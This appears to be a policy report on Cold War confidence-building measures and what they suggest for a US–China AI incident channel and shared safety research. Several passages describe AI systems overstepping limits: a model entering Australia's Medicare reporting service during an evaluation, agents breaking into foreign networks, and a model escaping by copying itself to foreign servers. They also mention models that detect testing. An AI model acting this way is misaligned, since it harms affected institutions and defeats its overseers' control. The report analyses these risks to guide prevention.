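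Washington and Moscow kept their hotline even when relations were bad. They agreed to add satellite connections in 1971, during détente, and fax machines in July 1984, at one of the worst points of the Cold War. After the Soviet Union collapsed, the hotline began to look superfluous, as DW's *Ukraine war* recounts, yet the two governments added email in 2008. In June 2026 Russia's deputy foreign minister, Sergei Ryabkov, said that the hotlines with Washington still worked, according to Life.ru's *Горячие линии работают* (2026).

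### The 1972 Incidents at Sea Agreement

In the 1960s, American and Soviet crews harassed each other with low passes, mock attacks and deliberate bumping. In May 1968 a Soviet bomber making another pass near the carrier Essex crashed into the Norwegian Sea, killing everyone on board. The United States proposed talks that year and the Soviet Union accepted in 1970. Naval staff then worked out the agreement in two nine-day sessions, according to the encyclopedia entry *Incidents‐At‐Sea Treaty, U.S.–Soviet*.

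Under the agreement, ships must stay well clear of each other, and crews may not simulate attacks or shine lights at the other side's bridge. Each navy gives notice, usually three to five days ahead, of activities that could endanger ships or aircraft. The navies report incidents through their attachés in the two capitals and meet every year to discuss them. The Soviet Union wanted fixed minimum distances, but the United States refused and also kept rules for encounters between submarines out of the agreement.

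Pedrozo (2012), in *The U.S.-China Incidents at Sea Agreement*, reports secondhand that incidents fell from 100 per year before the U.S.-Soviet agreement to 40 two years after it took effect. During the 1973 Arab-Israeli war, nearly 150 American and Soviet warships gathered in the eastern Mediterranean without a serious incident between them.

The agreement faced a harder test after détente ended. In April 1980, four months after the invasion of Afghanistan, the US Navy accused Soviet ships and aircraft of breaking the rules six times in eight days around the USS Harlan County in the Barents Sea. Two more incidents followed. The head of the US Navy considered postponing the annual meeting, due in Moscow in May. A Pentagon legal adviser objected that the meeting was the place to complain about violations, and that the Soviets might treat a postponement as a breach. The delegation went to Moscow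 as planned but declined the lavish social program (Winkler, 2022, *We Are Not Hearing About Any Fiftieth Anniversary IncSea Celebrations*). The meetings continued in this plainer style through 1983.

That September a Soviet fighter shot down a Korean airliner, KAL 007, and Soviet ships then interfered with American and Japanese recovery work in the Sea of Japan. The US Navy protested under the agreement. Admiral Sylvester Foley summarized the message as "Cut it out," adding, "and they did." Winkler (2016) quotes Foley in *Trust Began with a Lie* and explains that the Soviet Navy cared about the agreement because it provided a direct relationship with the US Navy, which no other Soviet service had with its American counterpart.

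The record since 2014 is worse. After Russia seized Crimea, Congress restricted cooperation between the two militaries. Russian attack aircraft flew low over the USS Donald Cook in 2016, and another passed within 200 yards of the USS Porter in 2017. Moss, writing for the U.S. Naval Institute, suggests that the fixed distances Moscow once wanted might now help, since crews can measure distance easily and have little time to judge whether an approaching aircraft is hostile. The two navies still met in 2017, and again in Moscow in May 2021, according to the U.S. Navy's *U.S. and Russian Navies Hold Annual INCSEA Consultations in Moscow* (2021). There appears to be no public record of a meeting since Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022.

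### Exercises, inspections and Open Skies

European governments applied the same idea to armies. The Stockholm Document of 1986 required 42 days' notice of exercises involving at least 13,000 troops or 300 tanks, and countries could no longer refuse all inspections. Its successor, the Vienna Document, dates from 1990. It also has countries exchange military information every year and allow others to observe major exercises, as the OSCE's *Vienna Document 2011* (2011) sets out. (The OSCE is the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe, which has 57 members, including Russia and the United States.)

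These rules worked best when nobody was planning an attack. Governments don't have to give advance notice of snap exercises, which the troops themselves learn of only when they start, and Russia held many large ones. In February 2022 Ukraine used the Vienna Document's procedure for unusual military activity to ask about the Russian forces near its border. Russia didn't answer, invaded later that month, and stopped supplying its annual data in 2023.

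The Vienna Document has formally survived, and the German Federal Foreign Office's *The Vienna Document on Confidence- and Security-Building Measures* (2025) still describes it as politically binding on all 57 members. But Vogel (2024), in *Troubled Waters*, judges that the war has put European confidence-building back to where it was before 1973. Vogel's assessment is more useful to anyone who wants to know whether Russian troops are moving. Even so, Ukraine's question had some value, because Russia's refusal to answer it was a warning.

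The Open Skies Treaty let its members fly unarmed observation aircraft over each other's territory. President Dwight Eisenhower proposed a similar arrangement in 1955, but governments did not sign the treaty until 1992, and it took effect in 2002. The United States left in November 2020, accusing Russia of restricting flights, and Russia left in December 2021. The treaty did not limit anyone's forces, so avoiding such limits is not enough to make a measure last.

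### The Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers

In September 1987 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to set up two offices, which opened in 1988, to exchange information around the clock below the level of heads of government. The offices transmit the notices required by arms control agreements, including notices of ballistic missile launches.

The Union of Concerned Scientists' *The United States and Russia Can't Give Up on Arms Control Now* points out that neither the centers nor the hotline came out of a formal treaty. This mattered when New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear forces, expired on February 5, 2026. President Trump had not taken up a Russian offer to keep its main limits for another year, according to the Arms Control Association's *Nuclear Disarmament Monitor* (2026). The treaty had produced much of the centers' work, including more than 25,000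 notices before Russia suspended its participation in 2023. But Ryabkov said in June that the separate agreements on missile launches and large strategic exercises remained in place. The centers handle notices under those agreements, so they are presumably still working.

### Silence in a crisis

In November 1983 NATO held Able Archer 83, an exercise in which headquarters staff practiced the steps leading to the use of nuclear weapons. Some Soviet aircraft in East Germany and Poland went on higher alert. A 1990 review for the US president's intelligence advisory board treated the danger as serious, but some historians doubt that Soviet leaders ever expected an attack. The hotline didn't help. Neither side used it, and the Americans saw nothing to explain because they didn't realize at the time how alarmed the Soviets might be. Advance notice could have helped, but the European rules of the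 time covered large troop maneuvers, not headquarters exercises. Even the 1989 agreement on strategic exercises applies only to those involving heavy bombers.

China has sometimes refused to talk. On April 1, 2001, a Chinese fighter collided with an American EP-3 reconnaissance plane about 70 miles from Hainan Island. The Chinese pilot was lost, and the damaged EP-3 landed on Hainan, where China held its crew for 11 days. American diplomats spent hours trying to reach Chinese officials who didn't take their calls. In 1998, the two countries had agreed on a hotline between their leaders and signed an agreement on maritime safety talks. They discussed the collision at a special meeting under that agreement in September, five months later. In February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon that had crossed the country, China's defense minister declined a call from his American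 counterpart, Lloyd Austin.

### What still operates in 2026

| Measure | Hostility of the early 1980s | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Hotline | Kept and upgraded | Working, according to Russia |
| Incidents at Sea Agreement | Annual meetings continued | No cancellation, but no known meeting since 2021 |
| Vienna Document | Did not exist yet | Formally binding, but Russia no longer supplies data |
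| Risk reduction centers | Did not exist yet | Probably working, with fewer notices to carry |
| Open Skies | Did not exist yet | Both the United States and Russia have left |

NATO and Russia also have an emergency channel, which a Russian official said was working, according to RT's *Грушко подтвердил наличие канала экстренной связи России и НАТО* (2026). The evidence for both this channel and the hotline comes from Russian officials quoted in Russian media. These officials have an interest in making Russia look responsible, but Washington and NATO could easily contradict them if the lines didn't work.

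There is much less contact beyond these emergency links. RIA Novosti's *У России и США нет диалога по контролю над вооружениями, заявил Рябков* (2026) reports that Ryabkov said in October 2026 that Russia and the United States had no dialogue on arms control apart from occasional meetings on the sidelines of other events. A month later the American, Chinese and Russian leaders met in Shenzhen and promised talks on nuclear risks but set no timetable, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026).

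### Did the measures work?

The absence of a nuclear war is weak evidence for any of these measures, because war was unlikely in any given year with or without them. Suppose that the chance of war between the two countries was 5 percent per decade without a hotline, and that a hotline might have halved it. Six decades of peace would be 86 percent likely if the hotline helped and 74 percent likely if it made no difference. Someone who initially thought these two possibilities equally likely should end up only 54 percent sure that the hotline helped.

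Incidents at sea happen often enough to count, so they are better evidence. A fall from 100 a year to 40 is too large to be luck, but the agreement may not have caused all of it. The two countries signed it at the 1972 summit along with nearly a dozen others, at the height of détente, and crews may have behaved better because their governments were getting on better. The agreement also followed a few unusually bad years, so some improvement was likely anyway. The figures also don't show how often the two navies met at sea.

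For every measure in the table, better relations could have produced both the measure and the calm that followed. The hotline followed the shock of the Cuban missile crisis, the European notices and the risk reduction centers came while Mikhail Gorbachev led the Soviet Union, and governments signed Open Skies after the Cold War had ended.

The years from 1980 to 1984 are therefore the most informative part of the record. Détente was over, so it can't explain why the navies kept meeting or why Soviet ships stopped harassing the recovery work after a protest. The cases are few, and the accounts come largely from American officers who took part in the meetings and were proud of them. Still, they are reasonable evidence that the naval agreement changed behavior. There is no comparable evidence for the hotline, because scholars can't easily access the messages from 10 of its 11 known uses.

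A confidence-building measure can also survive without doing any good. Governments have almost no reason to close a hotline, for example, because it costs very little to keep and is easy to ignore.

### Why some measures lasted

The measures that lasted were cheap, put no limits on forces and left most of the work to professionals. Naval officers on both sides had a personal interest in avoiding collisions, and their annual meetings would continue unless politicians decided to stop them. But the Vienna Document and Open Skies were also fairly cheap, set no limits on forces and relied on military specialists.

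The more important difference may be whether a country gains by being honest. A country that tests a missile wants its rival to know it is only a test, so it gains by sending a truthful notice even when relations are terrible, but a country massing troops for an invasion gains by hiding them. Inspections and troop notices can therefore create a prisoner's dilemma as soon as either side has something to hide, while launch notices don't, because neither side can do better by cheating. This would explain why launch notices have outlasted New START while Russia ignores the Vienna Document, although a handful of cases isn't enough to prove it.

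### What carries over to AI

If a developer in one country loses control of an AI system and it breaks into networks in another, both governments will want to establish quickly that this wasn't a deliberate attack. The country where the accident began gains from telling the other that it was an accident, just as a country gains from giving notice of a missile test. Such a notice could be worthwhile even in Preemption, because states that are racing can still want to avoid a war by mistake. Technical staff who meet on a fixed schedule could also build the kind of working relationship that the two navies had.

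Other features of these measures apply less well to AI. Early-warning satellites can detect a missile launch, so governments can check it against the advance notice they received. An AI accident may leave no such evidence, and a government could describe a real attack as an accident. Naval crews also knew whose ships they were facing, whereas tracing a cyberattack can take weeks.

The Incidents at Sea Agreement originally covered only military ships and aircraft. Pedrozo argues that a copy of it would do little for the United States and China, because civilian agencies and vessels carried out most of the Chinese harassment between 2005 and 2009. Private companies build most advanced AI, so an AI agreement between two governments or militaries could miss the most likely source of trouble unless each government also required its companies to report accidents.

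Miotto (2025), in *The Vienna Document 2011 and Military Applications of Artificial Intelligence*, proposes using the Vienna Document as a model for transparency about military AI. The Vienna Document provides ready-made procedures, and exchanging information might well reduce suspicion between countries that don't intend to attack. But it is a poor model for a policy that has to work in a hostile race, because Russia stopped cooperating when the information mattered most, and because software is much harder to see than armies.

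AI may also leave less time for negotiation. The first proposals for a hotline came in 1958, five years before it opened, and the naval agreement took four years from the first American offer. Such delays would be too long in a close race. After the Cuban crisis frightened both governments, though, they went from a formal proposal to a signed hotline agreement in only about six months. Officials could draft similar agreements for AI in advance, in case an accident or better relations make it possible to sign them.

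None of these measures stopped the arms race. The combined American and Soviet nuclear stockpile kept growing until the mid-1980s, more than twenty years after the hotline opened. Similar measures for AI could make accidental war less likely, but they would do little to reduce the risk that a developer racing to stay ahead loses control of its system.

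## Would a US–China crisis channel for AI help in every kind of race?

The United States and China have promised to set up a channel for warning each other about AI incidents, but have said little in public about how it would work.

### What the two governments agreed

During President Trump's visit to Beijing in May 2026, he and President Xi Jinping agreed that their governments should hold talks on AI, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). Officials held a first AI dialogue in September as part of a round of trade talks, as Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) reports. Xi then made a state visit to the United States from September 23 to 25. Afterward the White House and China's State Council published similar statements, which ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes:

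| Point | White House | State Council |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the talks | U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China-U.S. AI Dialogue |
| Subject | Risks and benefits related to SI | Risks and benefits related to AI |
| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
| Channel | For "SI incidents" | For "AI incidents" |

"Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's preferred term for AI, so the channel isn't limited to systems far more capable than people. The White House said the two leaders had agreed on the term, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026), but the Chinese statement doesn't use it. ABC News' *China and the US agree* (2026) reports that the two sides also agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communications between their militaries.

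On November 10, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said each side could use the channel to quickly warn the other if one of its own AI systems was involved in a serious incident (EconoTimes, *U.S. and China Plan AI Incident Channel for Advanced Models*, 2026). A week later, public statements still didn't specify who would staff the channel, which incidents to report or what should happen after an alert (EconoTimes, *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear*, 2026). The second article cites Christopher LaRoche, who warned in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists that without shared criteria, a government could mistake a technical event for an attack.

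Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on November 19. Bessent said they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, and that neither side should launch a major military operation without human involvement. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports these remarks but doesn't mention the incident channel. According to Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026), neither government has explained how the military understanding will work. It is also unclear whether officials held the separate dialogue session due in November, or whether the channel is open yet.

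### How a channel could work

A workable procedure might look like this:

1. A company that discovers an incident tells its own government within a few hours.
2. A duty officer sends the other government a short notice explaining what happened, where and when, and whether the AI system is still running.
3. The receiving officer confirms that the notice has arrived and passes it to technical staff, who compare it with their own records.
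4. Each side can ask the other for help, such as blocking a network address or shutting down a server.
5. The sender provides updates at fixed times until both sides agree that the incident is over.

Suppose an American company's AI agent breaks into a Chinese hospital network during a test. A notice sent through the crisis channel would list the times of the intrusion and the network addresses the agent used. Chinese technicians could find these in their logs, block the addresses and look for anything the agent left behind. If the logs matched the notice, the American explanation would also be more believable, since attackers rarely reveal their route into a network.

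If a developer loses control of a model and it copies itself to servers in the other country, the developer's government can't switch those servers off. Its notice to the other government would have to describe how to recognize the copies and how dangerous they might be. Mengesha describes a case in which a model escapes but fails to improve itself further, so nobody knows how great the risk is. The two governments would need to decide in advance whether to report such a case at once or wait until they understood it better.

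The channel would work differently if one side mistook ordinary activity for preparation for war. Suppose American analysts notice a Chinese data center suddenly running at full power while someone is probing US military networks, and they think China might be preparing an attack. Washington would use the channel to ask what was happening, and Beijing would have to answer within an agreed time. But Washington would struggle to check an answer such as "this is a commercial training run." The channel would therefore work better if each side announced its largest training runs in advance and the other had some way to verify the announcements.

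### What one incident would have required

In June 2026 an OpenAI model entered non-public parts of Australia's Medicare Statistics Reporting Service during an internal training and evaluation exercise. EconoTimes reports that OpenAI said it had no evidence that anyone had accessed records tied to individual patients. The Australian government heard about the breach only in September, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable."

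If the service had belonged to the Chinese government, the procedure above might have produced the following reports. The deadlines are invented.

| Time since OpenAI discovered the breach | Report |
|---|---|
| 6 hours | OpenAI tells the US government that its model entered a foreign government's system, and whether the model is still running |
| 12 hours | Washington tells Beijing which service the model entered, when and from which addresses, and says that the breach wasn't a deliberate attack |
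| 1 week | Washington reports whether the model reached personal records and how OpenAI will prevent a repeat |

A warning could have arrived in June, but only if OpenAI had noticed the breach promptly and been required to report it, because a crisis channel between governments can't make up for a company's delay in reporting.

Whether Washington would have reported this breach depends on the definition of a serious incident. A threshold based on harm might have excluded it because its effects were minor, while one based on the type of event, such as any unauthorized entry into the other government's systems, would have included it. An event-based threshold seems better for a crisis channel because officials can apply it before they know how much harm the incident has done.

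### The channel in the four strategic worlds

In the Trust world, where each state pauses only if it expects the other to, a misread incident could start a race. In the earlier example of two equal states, where a disaster is twice as bad as a safe win is good, a state should pause only if it is at least 79 percent sure that its rival will. Suppose a state is 85 percent sure, then finds that the rival's AI has broken into one of the state's laboratories. If it thinks a racing rival is three times as likely as a pausing one to cause such a break-in, its confidence falls to 65 percent and it races. But if the rival quickly provides an explanation that technicians can check, and this lowers the state's estimate from three times as likely to 1.2 times, its confidence falls only to 83 percent and it keeps pausing.

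A crisis channel wouldn't stop both states from racing in Preemption, but it might still be very useful there. Hurried development makes accidents more likely, and hostile governments are quicker to suspect an attack.

In Subversion, only the trailing state races. The leader would value warnings about the trailing state's accidents, but the trailing state might hide these accidents because they would confirm that it was cutting corners. To encourage reporting, the leader could offer technical help and promise not to publicize the incident.

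In Safe Harmony, both states pause anyway. Existing models could still cause incidents, however, so the channel would be a cheap precaution.

The channel could do harm if it made leaders too confident. In the example of two equal states, a joint pause is possible only if both think a disaster is at least 1.6 times as bad as a safe win is good. If the channel convinced them that they could contain an escaped model, and this lowered their estimate of that ratio from 1.7 to 1.5, both would race. This effect is probably small, since the channel would do little to stop a superintelligence. But governments shouldn't present the channel as protection against losing control of one.

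### False messages and silence

A government that had launched a cyberattack could use the channel to claim it was an accident. If attackers always made this claim, the other side would learn nothing from it.

Requiring evidence would make lying harder. Suppose a valid notice must include logs that the receiver can check, and the sender must shut the system down at once. A government that discovers an intrusion might initially think there is a 90 percent chance that it was an accident. If governments would send such a notice after 95 percent of accidents but only 20 percent of attacks, receiving one would raise that chance to 98 percent.

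Receiving no notice would lower it to 36 percent. A channel that usually works therefore makes silence more alarming, even if the cause is a slow company or an official waiting for permission. China's record of unanswered calls makes this a serious problem. Daily test messages would help distinguish a broken line from a refusal to talk. Duty officers should be able to send a first notice without their leaders' approval, and the receiving government should ask about a missing notice before drawing conclusions.

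### Speed, secrecy and political theater

An AI agent could do a lot of damage before two officials finish a phone call. Chatham House, a British think tank, recommends building "kill switches" into AI systems and giving governments emergency powers that take effect automatically under predefined conditions. Computers could also automatically exchange technical details, such as addresses to block.

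Decisions about retaliation should be slower. The Shenzhen understanding could help, because a human who has to approve a major strike may have time to read an explanation first. But the understanding is hard to verify, and the public accounts don't define a "major" operation.

Governments may also be reluctant to report accidents that reveal poor security or the abilities of an unreleased model. They have good reason to report a break-in that the other side will probably discover anyway, but much less reason to report an accident that stayed within their borders. The channel would therefore probably carry more reports of cross-border intrusions than of early failures to control a model, even though the latter might be the more valuable warning. Governments could limit what they disclose by describing an incident's effects without explaining its cause. Kyle Chan of Brookings similarly suggests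 that cooperation might begin with limited technical exchanges that don't reveal sensitive details.

Some evidence suggests that the agreement is mostly for show. ChinaTechNews' *China, US to open AI 'comm channel'* (2026) describes Xi's September visit as "marked more by pomp than substance." Liu (2026), of the Council on Foreign Relations, compared the two governments' accounts of their May summit and found that both claimed stability but meant different things by it. Chinese commentators also expressed distrust, saying in July that Washington wanted AI talks because it feared losing its advantage (Asia Times, 2026). Trump said in September that he was reluctant to add new guardrails (ChinaTechNews, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). In Shenzhen he opposed global AI rules, while Xi urged the two countries to coordinate on safety (EconoTimes,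 *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination*, 2026).

However, a warning channel would require much less of Trump than global rules would. The Shenzhen meeting went ahead three days after the United States tightened its restrictions on China's access to AI chips, so contact between the leaders can continue despite at least some friction. So far, the channel is only a promise, with no published procedure. Naming the responsible offices and holding a joint drill would be better evidence of serious intent than another summit statement.

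### Proposals that go beyond a telephone line

Chatham House recommends several preparations for an AI crisis, and Mengesha proposes a registry of planned responses. They would add the following to a basic line between governments:

| Proposal | What it adds |
|---|---|
| Agreements drafted in advance | Terms that leaders can adopt quickly when a crisis makes them willing |
| Agreed "red lines" | A shared idea of which events require a response |
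| Emergency links between companies and governments | Facts that only the companies have |
| Rapid-response teams | Experts who can diagnose an incident and help to contain it |
| Joint attribution | A common account of who or what caused the incident |
| Scenario exercises | Practice before a real emergency |
| Response registry | Knowledge of what others plan to do after an alert |

Drafting agreements early has worked in other fields. Chatham House notes that an amendment to phase down HFCs, a group of industrial chemicals, was ready years before governments adopted it in 2016. Some of Chatham House's other ideas suit allies better than rivals. It proposes starting rapid-response teams among countries that already share intelligence, and its example of successful joint attribution is a 2024 case in which Britain and the European Union blamed Russia for a cyber threat. Investigating an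 incident jointly with the country suspected of causing it would be much harder.

Mengesha's registry would deal most directly with what happens after an alert. An independent panel would write the emergency scenarios. AI companies, cloud providers, infrastructure operators and government agencies would file plans stating what would make them act, what they would do and what resources they would commit. A public authority would compare the plans and look for gaps, such as a cloud provider planning to wait for a government order before shutting down servers while the government planned to wait for the provider's advice. Drills and real incidents would lead to new scenarios.

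To support this kind of planning, Mengesha cites climate cooperation experiments in which people stopped contributing when they didn't know where a catastrophic threshold lay, and attributes this to doubt about how others would respond. A registry could reduce that doubt, but people would still not know where the threshold was. Mengesha also points to existing international systems that would fill gaps in the US–China channel. The International Health Regulations set time limits for reporting health threats, and the International Atomic Energy Agency has standard categories for nuclear incidents.

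The registry's incentives would be hard to apply between rival governments. The authority could favor companies with good plans when awarding government contracts, and it might require companies to post bonds that they would lose if they failed to act as promised. No authority can impose these incentives on both the United States and China. Each country could instead run its own registry and share only its plans for notifying the other and containing an incident. Neither should share its plans for retaliation, because the other could use them to judge how far it could safely go.

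Companies may resist even a domestic registry, since vague plans leave them more room to bargain with regulators and competitors. But if there is no registry, a duty officer in Washington might promise Beijing to shut down servers without knowing whether the American company that owns them would cooperate.

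## Can rivals share safety research without speeding up the race?

Besides using a crisis channel after accidents, rivals could try to prevent them by exchanging methods for testing, monitoring and controlling AI systems.

Suppose a new safety method would let each of two developers lower the risk of a disaster by 1 percentage point, and a disaster would cost each of them 1,000 units. The developer that invents the method saves 10 units if it alone uses it and 20 if its rival does too, so it gains by giving the method away. Safety knowledge therefore resembles a public good, which many people can use at once but private companies tend to underfund. If the method cost 25 units to invent, neither developer would pay for it alone, although together they would save 40. *Position* (2025) applies this argument, from the economist Kenneth Arrow, to AI. It proposes requiring leading labs to release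 small "analog" versions of their models for outsiders to study.

### Reasons to keep safety research secret

Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025), in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, describe four risks of working with a rival:

- The research may raise AI capabilities everywhere. Training models on people's ratings of their answers, for example, makes them both safer and more useful.
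- It may help the rival more than the country that shares it.
- It may expose other secrets. To study whether AI could attack a power grid, researchers may need to know the grid's weaknesses.
- The rival may sabotage joint work, for instance by hiding a backdoor in shared software.

*Misalignment or misuse?* (2025) adds that current techniques for aligning AI with human intentions can increase the risk of misuse. A model that reliably does what its operators want is also more useful to operators who want to do harm.

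Even a bare warning can help a competitor. *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals* (Ding, 2026) models a lab that finds verifiable evidence of a dangerous capability. If the lab publishes the evidence, defenders can protect themselves, but a rival may infer that the lab is ahead and speed up its own research. Advanced labs lose the most from this, so they stay silent more often. Paying labs to report can make matters worse. Unless the rival already speeds up after every warning, a 50% larger reward produces 50% more warnings and makes the rival 50% more likely to respond to each one, so the overall chance that the rival speeds up becomes 2.25 times as high.

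In Ding's model, voluntary warnings are still worthwhile when a lab's only reward is a lower risk of a shared accident. A lab would issue a warning that speeds up a rival only if the warning reduced that risk on balance. Confidential reports to a narrower audience can also make rivals less likely to speed up after each public warning.

### Why faster safety progress helps but may not end a race

In Fudenberg and Koh's model, faster safety progress (a higher g) favors pacing. Firms that keep level with the safety threshold can then grow faster, so they give up less by not racing.

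But racing can remain an equilibrium however fast safety improves. Suppose the hazard rises steadily as capabilities move further above the threshold, and call the rate of increase the slope. With the profit rates used earlier (α = 2 and β = 1) and a discount rate of 3, their formulas give these ranges:

| Safety speed (g) | Only racing if the slope is below | Racing and pacing | Only pacing if the slope is above |
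|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.9 | 2.9 to 7.5 | 7.5 |
| 0.9 | 2.2 | 2.2 to 4.75 | 4.75 |
| Almost 1, the firms' top speed | 2 | 2 to 4 | 4 |

Raising the safety speed from 0.5 to 0.9 makes pacing possible at a slope of 2.5 and removes the racing equilibrium at a slope of 5. At a slope of 3, firms that expect each other to race will race at any of these safety speeds. If the hazard instead jumped to a fixed level at the threshold, fast enough safety progress would always rule out racing.

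The safety speed is an input to the model, but racing may itself slow safety research. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) points out that researchers use current AI systems to develop safety methods. If companies replace their systems twice as quickly, each generation is available for half as long, and researchers make less progress on safety before the next one arrives.

Fudenberg and Koh also find that a higher hazard favors pacing. Unlike research that raises the threshold, research that only reduces the danger above it can therefore discourage pacing. With g at 0.5, lowering the slope from 3.5 to 2.5 removes the pacing equilibrium.

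### Spending added safety on added speed

People sometimes respond to a safety improvement by taking more risk, which economists call risk compensation. *Notes on risk compensation* shows how this could happen with an AI lab that has no competitors. In its model, the lab chooses a capability level, C, after others have done an amount of safety work, S. More capability makes success more valuable but catastrophe more likely.

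For example, suppose the chance of avoiding catastrophe is e^(-C/S), and the lab values catastrophe at 0 and success at C + 5, where 5 is the value of a world without advanced AI. The lab's best choice is then C = S - 5, or zero if S is below 5. The last column shows the result if the lab can't raise C above 5, or gains nothing by doing so.

| Safety work (S) | Capability chosen (C) | Chance of catastrophe | Chance if C can't exceed 5 |
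|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0 | 0% | 0% |
| 10 | 5 | 39% | 39% |
| 20 | 15 | 53% | 22% |
| 40 | 35 | 58% | 12% |

Doubling the safety work from 10 to 20 makes a catastrophe more likely if there is no limit on capability, but much less likely if there is one. *Notes on risk compensation* uses air travel to illustrate both effects. If planes still crashed as often as the first prototypes did, hardly anyone would fly and there would be fewer crashes in total. Once planes were safe enough for wide use, further improvements greatly reduced the risk per flight, because airlines had little to gain from flying recklessly.

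Competition can strengthen the effect. Modeling Cooperation, a research group, built an interactive version of a model by Robert Trager, Paolo Bova and others in which companies trade safety for performance. A safety breakthrough lets companies take more risk to beat their rivals, which can cancel the breakthrough's entire benefit. Small breakthroughs are most useful when companies already push performance as far as they can, because they can't easily trade the added safety for more performance.

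These models show that an offset is possible, but they don't establish how large it is for AI. In a close race, a small gain in capability might decide who wins, so AI developers probably have more reason than airlines to trade safety for speed. The possible offset is a reason to combine safety research with limits on capability, but a poor reason to stop the research.

### What rivals could work on together

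Bucknall and colleagues assess four areas against their list of risks:

| Area | What rivals could do | Main danger | Assessment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verification | Develop ways to check claims about models and chips | Learning about a rival's hardware, or hiding a backdoor in the tools | Better suited |
| Protocols | Agree on safety procedures, incident definitions and security standards | Countries bending standards to suit their own companies | Better suited |
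| Infrastructure | Share testing software or a computing cluster | Using the same resources to build stronger or harmful AI | Harder |
| Evaluations | Improve tests of what models can do and how safe they are | Revealing secrets, or ways to get more out of a model | Harder |

Protocols are relatively safe to share because they mostly consist of what all sides already know. The risk varies more for evaluations. Rivals could jointly test models for false or biased content without revealing much. Tests of hacking ability are more sensitive, and working on them together could also reveal how skilled testers get the best performance from a model. Telling a model to "think step by step," for instance, greatly improved its results on many tasks.

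RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025) is more cautious, suggesting that it may be safer to avoid technical cooperation altogether and discuss risk management and incident reporting instead. That would exclude some useful research with little military value, such as work on making tests reliable. But Bucknall and colleagues rank areas of cooperation by risk and don't set out to compare the benefits of each. They touch on risk compensation only when they mention that safety advances can make a system more suitable for release.

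### What researchers and governments already share

*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper, Mindermann et al., 2026) is a shared list of priorities that came out of a meeting Singapore hosted in May 2026. Its more than 100 contributors included staff of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Alibaba, ByteDance and Huawei, all acting as individuals. They call for tests that still work when a model detects that it is being tested, better ways to check AI systems that oversee other AI systems, and shared reporting of serious cyber incidents. They also give more weight than in 2025 to helping society withstand failures that developers don't prevent.

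The Singapore Consensus holds that agreeing on priorities and sharing many of the results often "serves every party at little to no competitive cost." This is plausible for the list of priorities, but too optimistic for some of the research it covers. Harder tests of how well AI can hack, for example, could give developers a target to aim for.

The network of national AI institutes has done more than set priorities. In a pilot exercise, its members tested models together using software from Britain and Singapore. China is not a member, so the exercise provides little evidence about cooperation between rivals. The Singapore contributors included staff from the British, Japanese and South Korean institutes and from a Chinese government think tank, but none from the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

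American and Chinese scientists work together more than their governments do. Bucknall and colleagues report that in 2017 China overtook Britain as the most common foreign partner of American AI safety researchers, although most American papers in the field have no foreign co-authors. The two governments held AI talks in Geneva in May 2024 and agreed that November to keep humans in control of decisions to use nuclear weapons, but neither step involved joint research.

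The United States and China both took part in the first international scientific report on AI safety, published in interim form in 2024. The second edition, by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), lists China but not the United States among the governments that nominated its expert panel. In October 2026, a week after Xi's visit, President Trump rejected calls to work with China on AI safety and announced a voluntary accord with the leaders of six American technology companies (The Star, *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety*, 2026). *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) proposes that companies work together on safety research to avoid a race to the bottom. Given these events, that kind of cooperation looks easier within the United States than between it and China.

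### How the United States shared nuclear locks

In the early 1960s the United States gave the Soviet Union basic designs for permissive action links, devices that prevent anyone from detonating a nuclear weapon without authorization. Americans would be safer if no Soviet officer could start a war alone. Bucknall and colleagues explain that the early devices were simple enough to describe without revealing sensitive information about the weapons.

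Many AI safety methods make a model more useful, whereas a lock on a bomb doesn't make the bomb more powerful. The closest AI equivalent to such a lock might be a reliable way to shut a system down or to stop unauthorized people from using it. Even a lock could encourage some risk-taking, since a government that trusts its locks might station weapons in more places.

RAND also concludes from this case that experts who already know each other can make later cooperation possible. US–China nuclear work shows that such contacts can outlast official support. In *A Personal Perspective of U.S.-China Nuclear Science and Security Cooperation*, Hecker (2026) recalls that the two countries cooperated on nuclear science, power, safety and security after relations opened in the 1970s, and that China was eager to learn from a much stronger partner. They opened a joint nuclear security center near Beijing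 in 2016. According to NTI, a nonprofit that works on nuclear security, rivalry has since derailed official cooperation, but experts from both countries still met at the center in July 2026. AI rivals are much more evenly matched than the United States and China were in nuclear technology, so the leader has more to lose by sharing.

### Sharing in the four strategic worlds

The model of Roussel and colleagues can show how sharing might change a race. Suppose it cuts the chance that a racing winner causes a disaster from 15 to 5 percent, without making racing any slower. For two equal states in a winner-takes-all race with technological uncertainty of 0.1, the formulas then give:

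| Cost of disaster (C) | Before sharing | After sharing |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Both race, 15% risk | Both race, 5% risk |
| 4 | Both pause, no risk, or both race, 15% risk | Both race, 5% risk |
| 10 | Both pause, no risk | Both pause, no risk, or both race, 5% risk |

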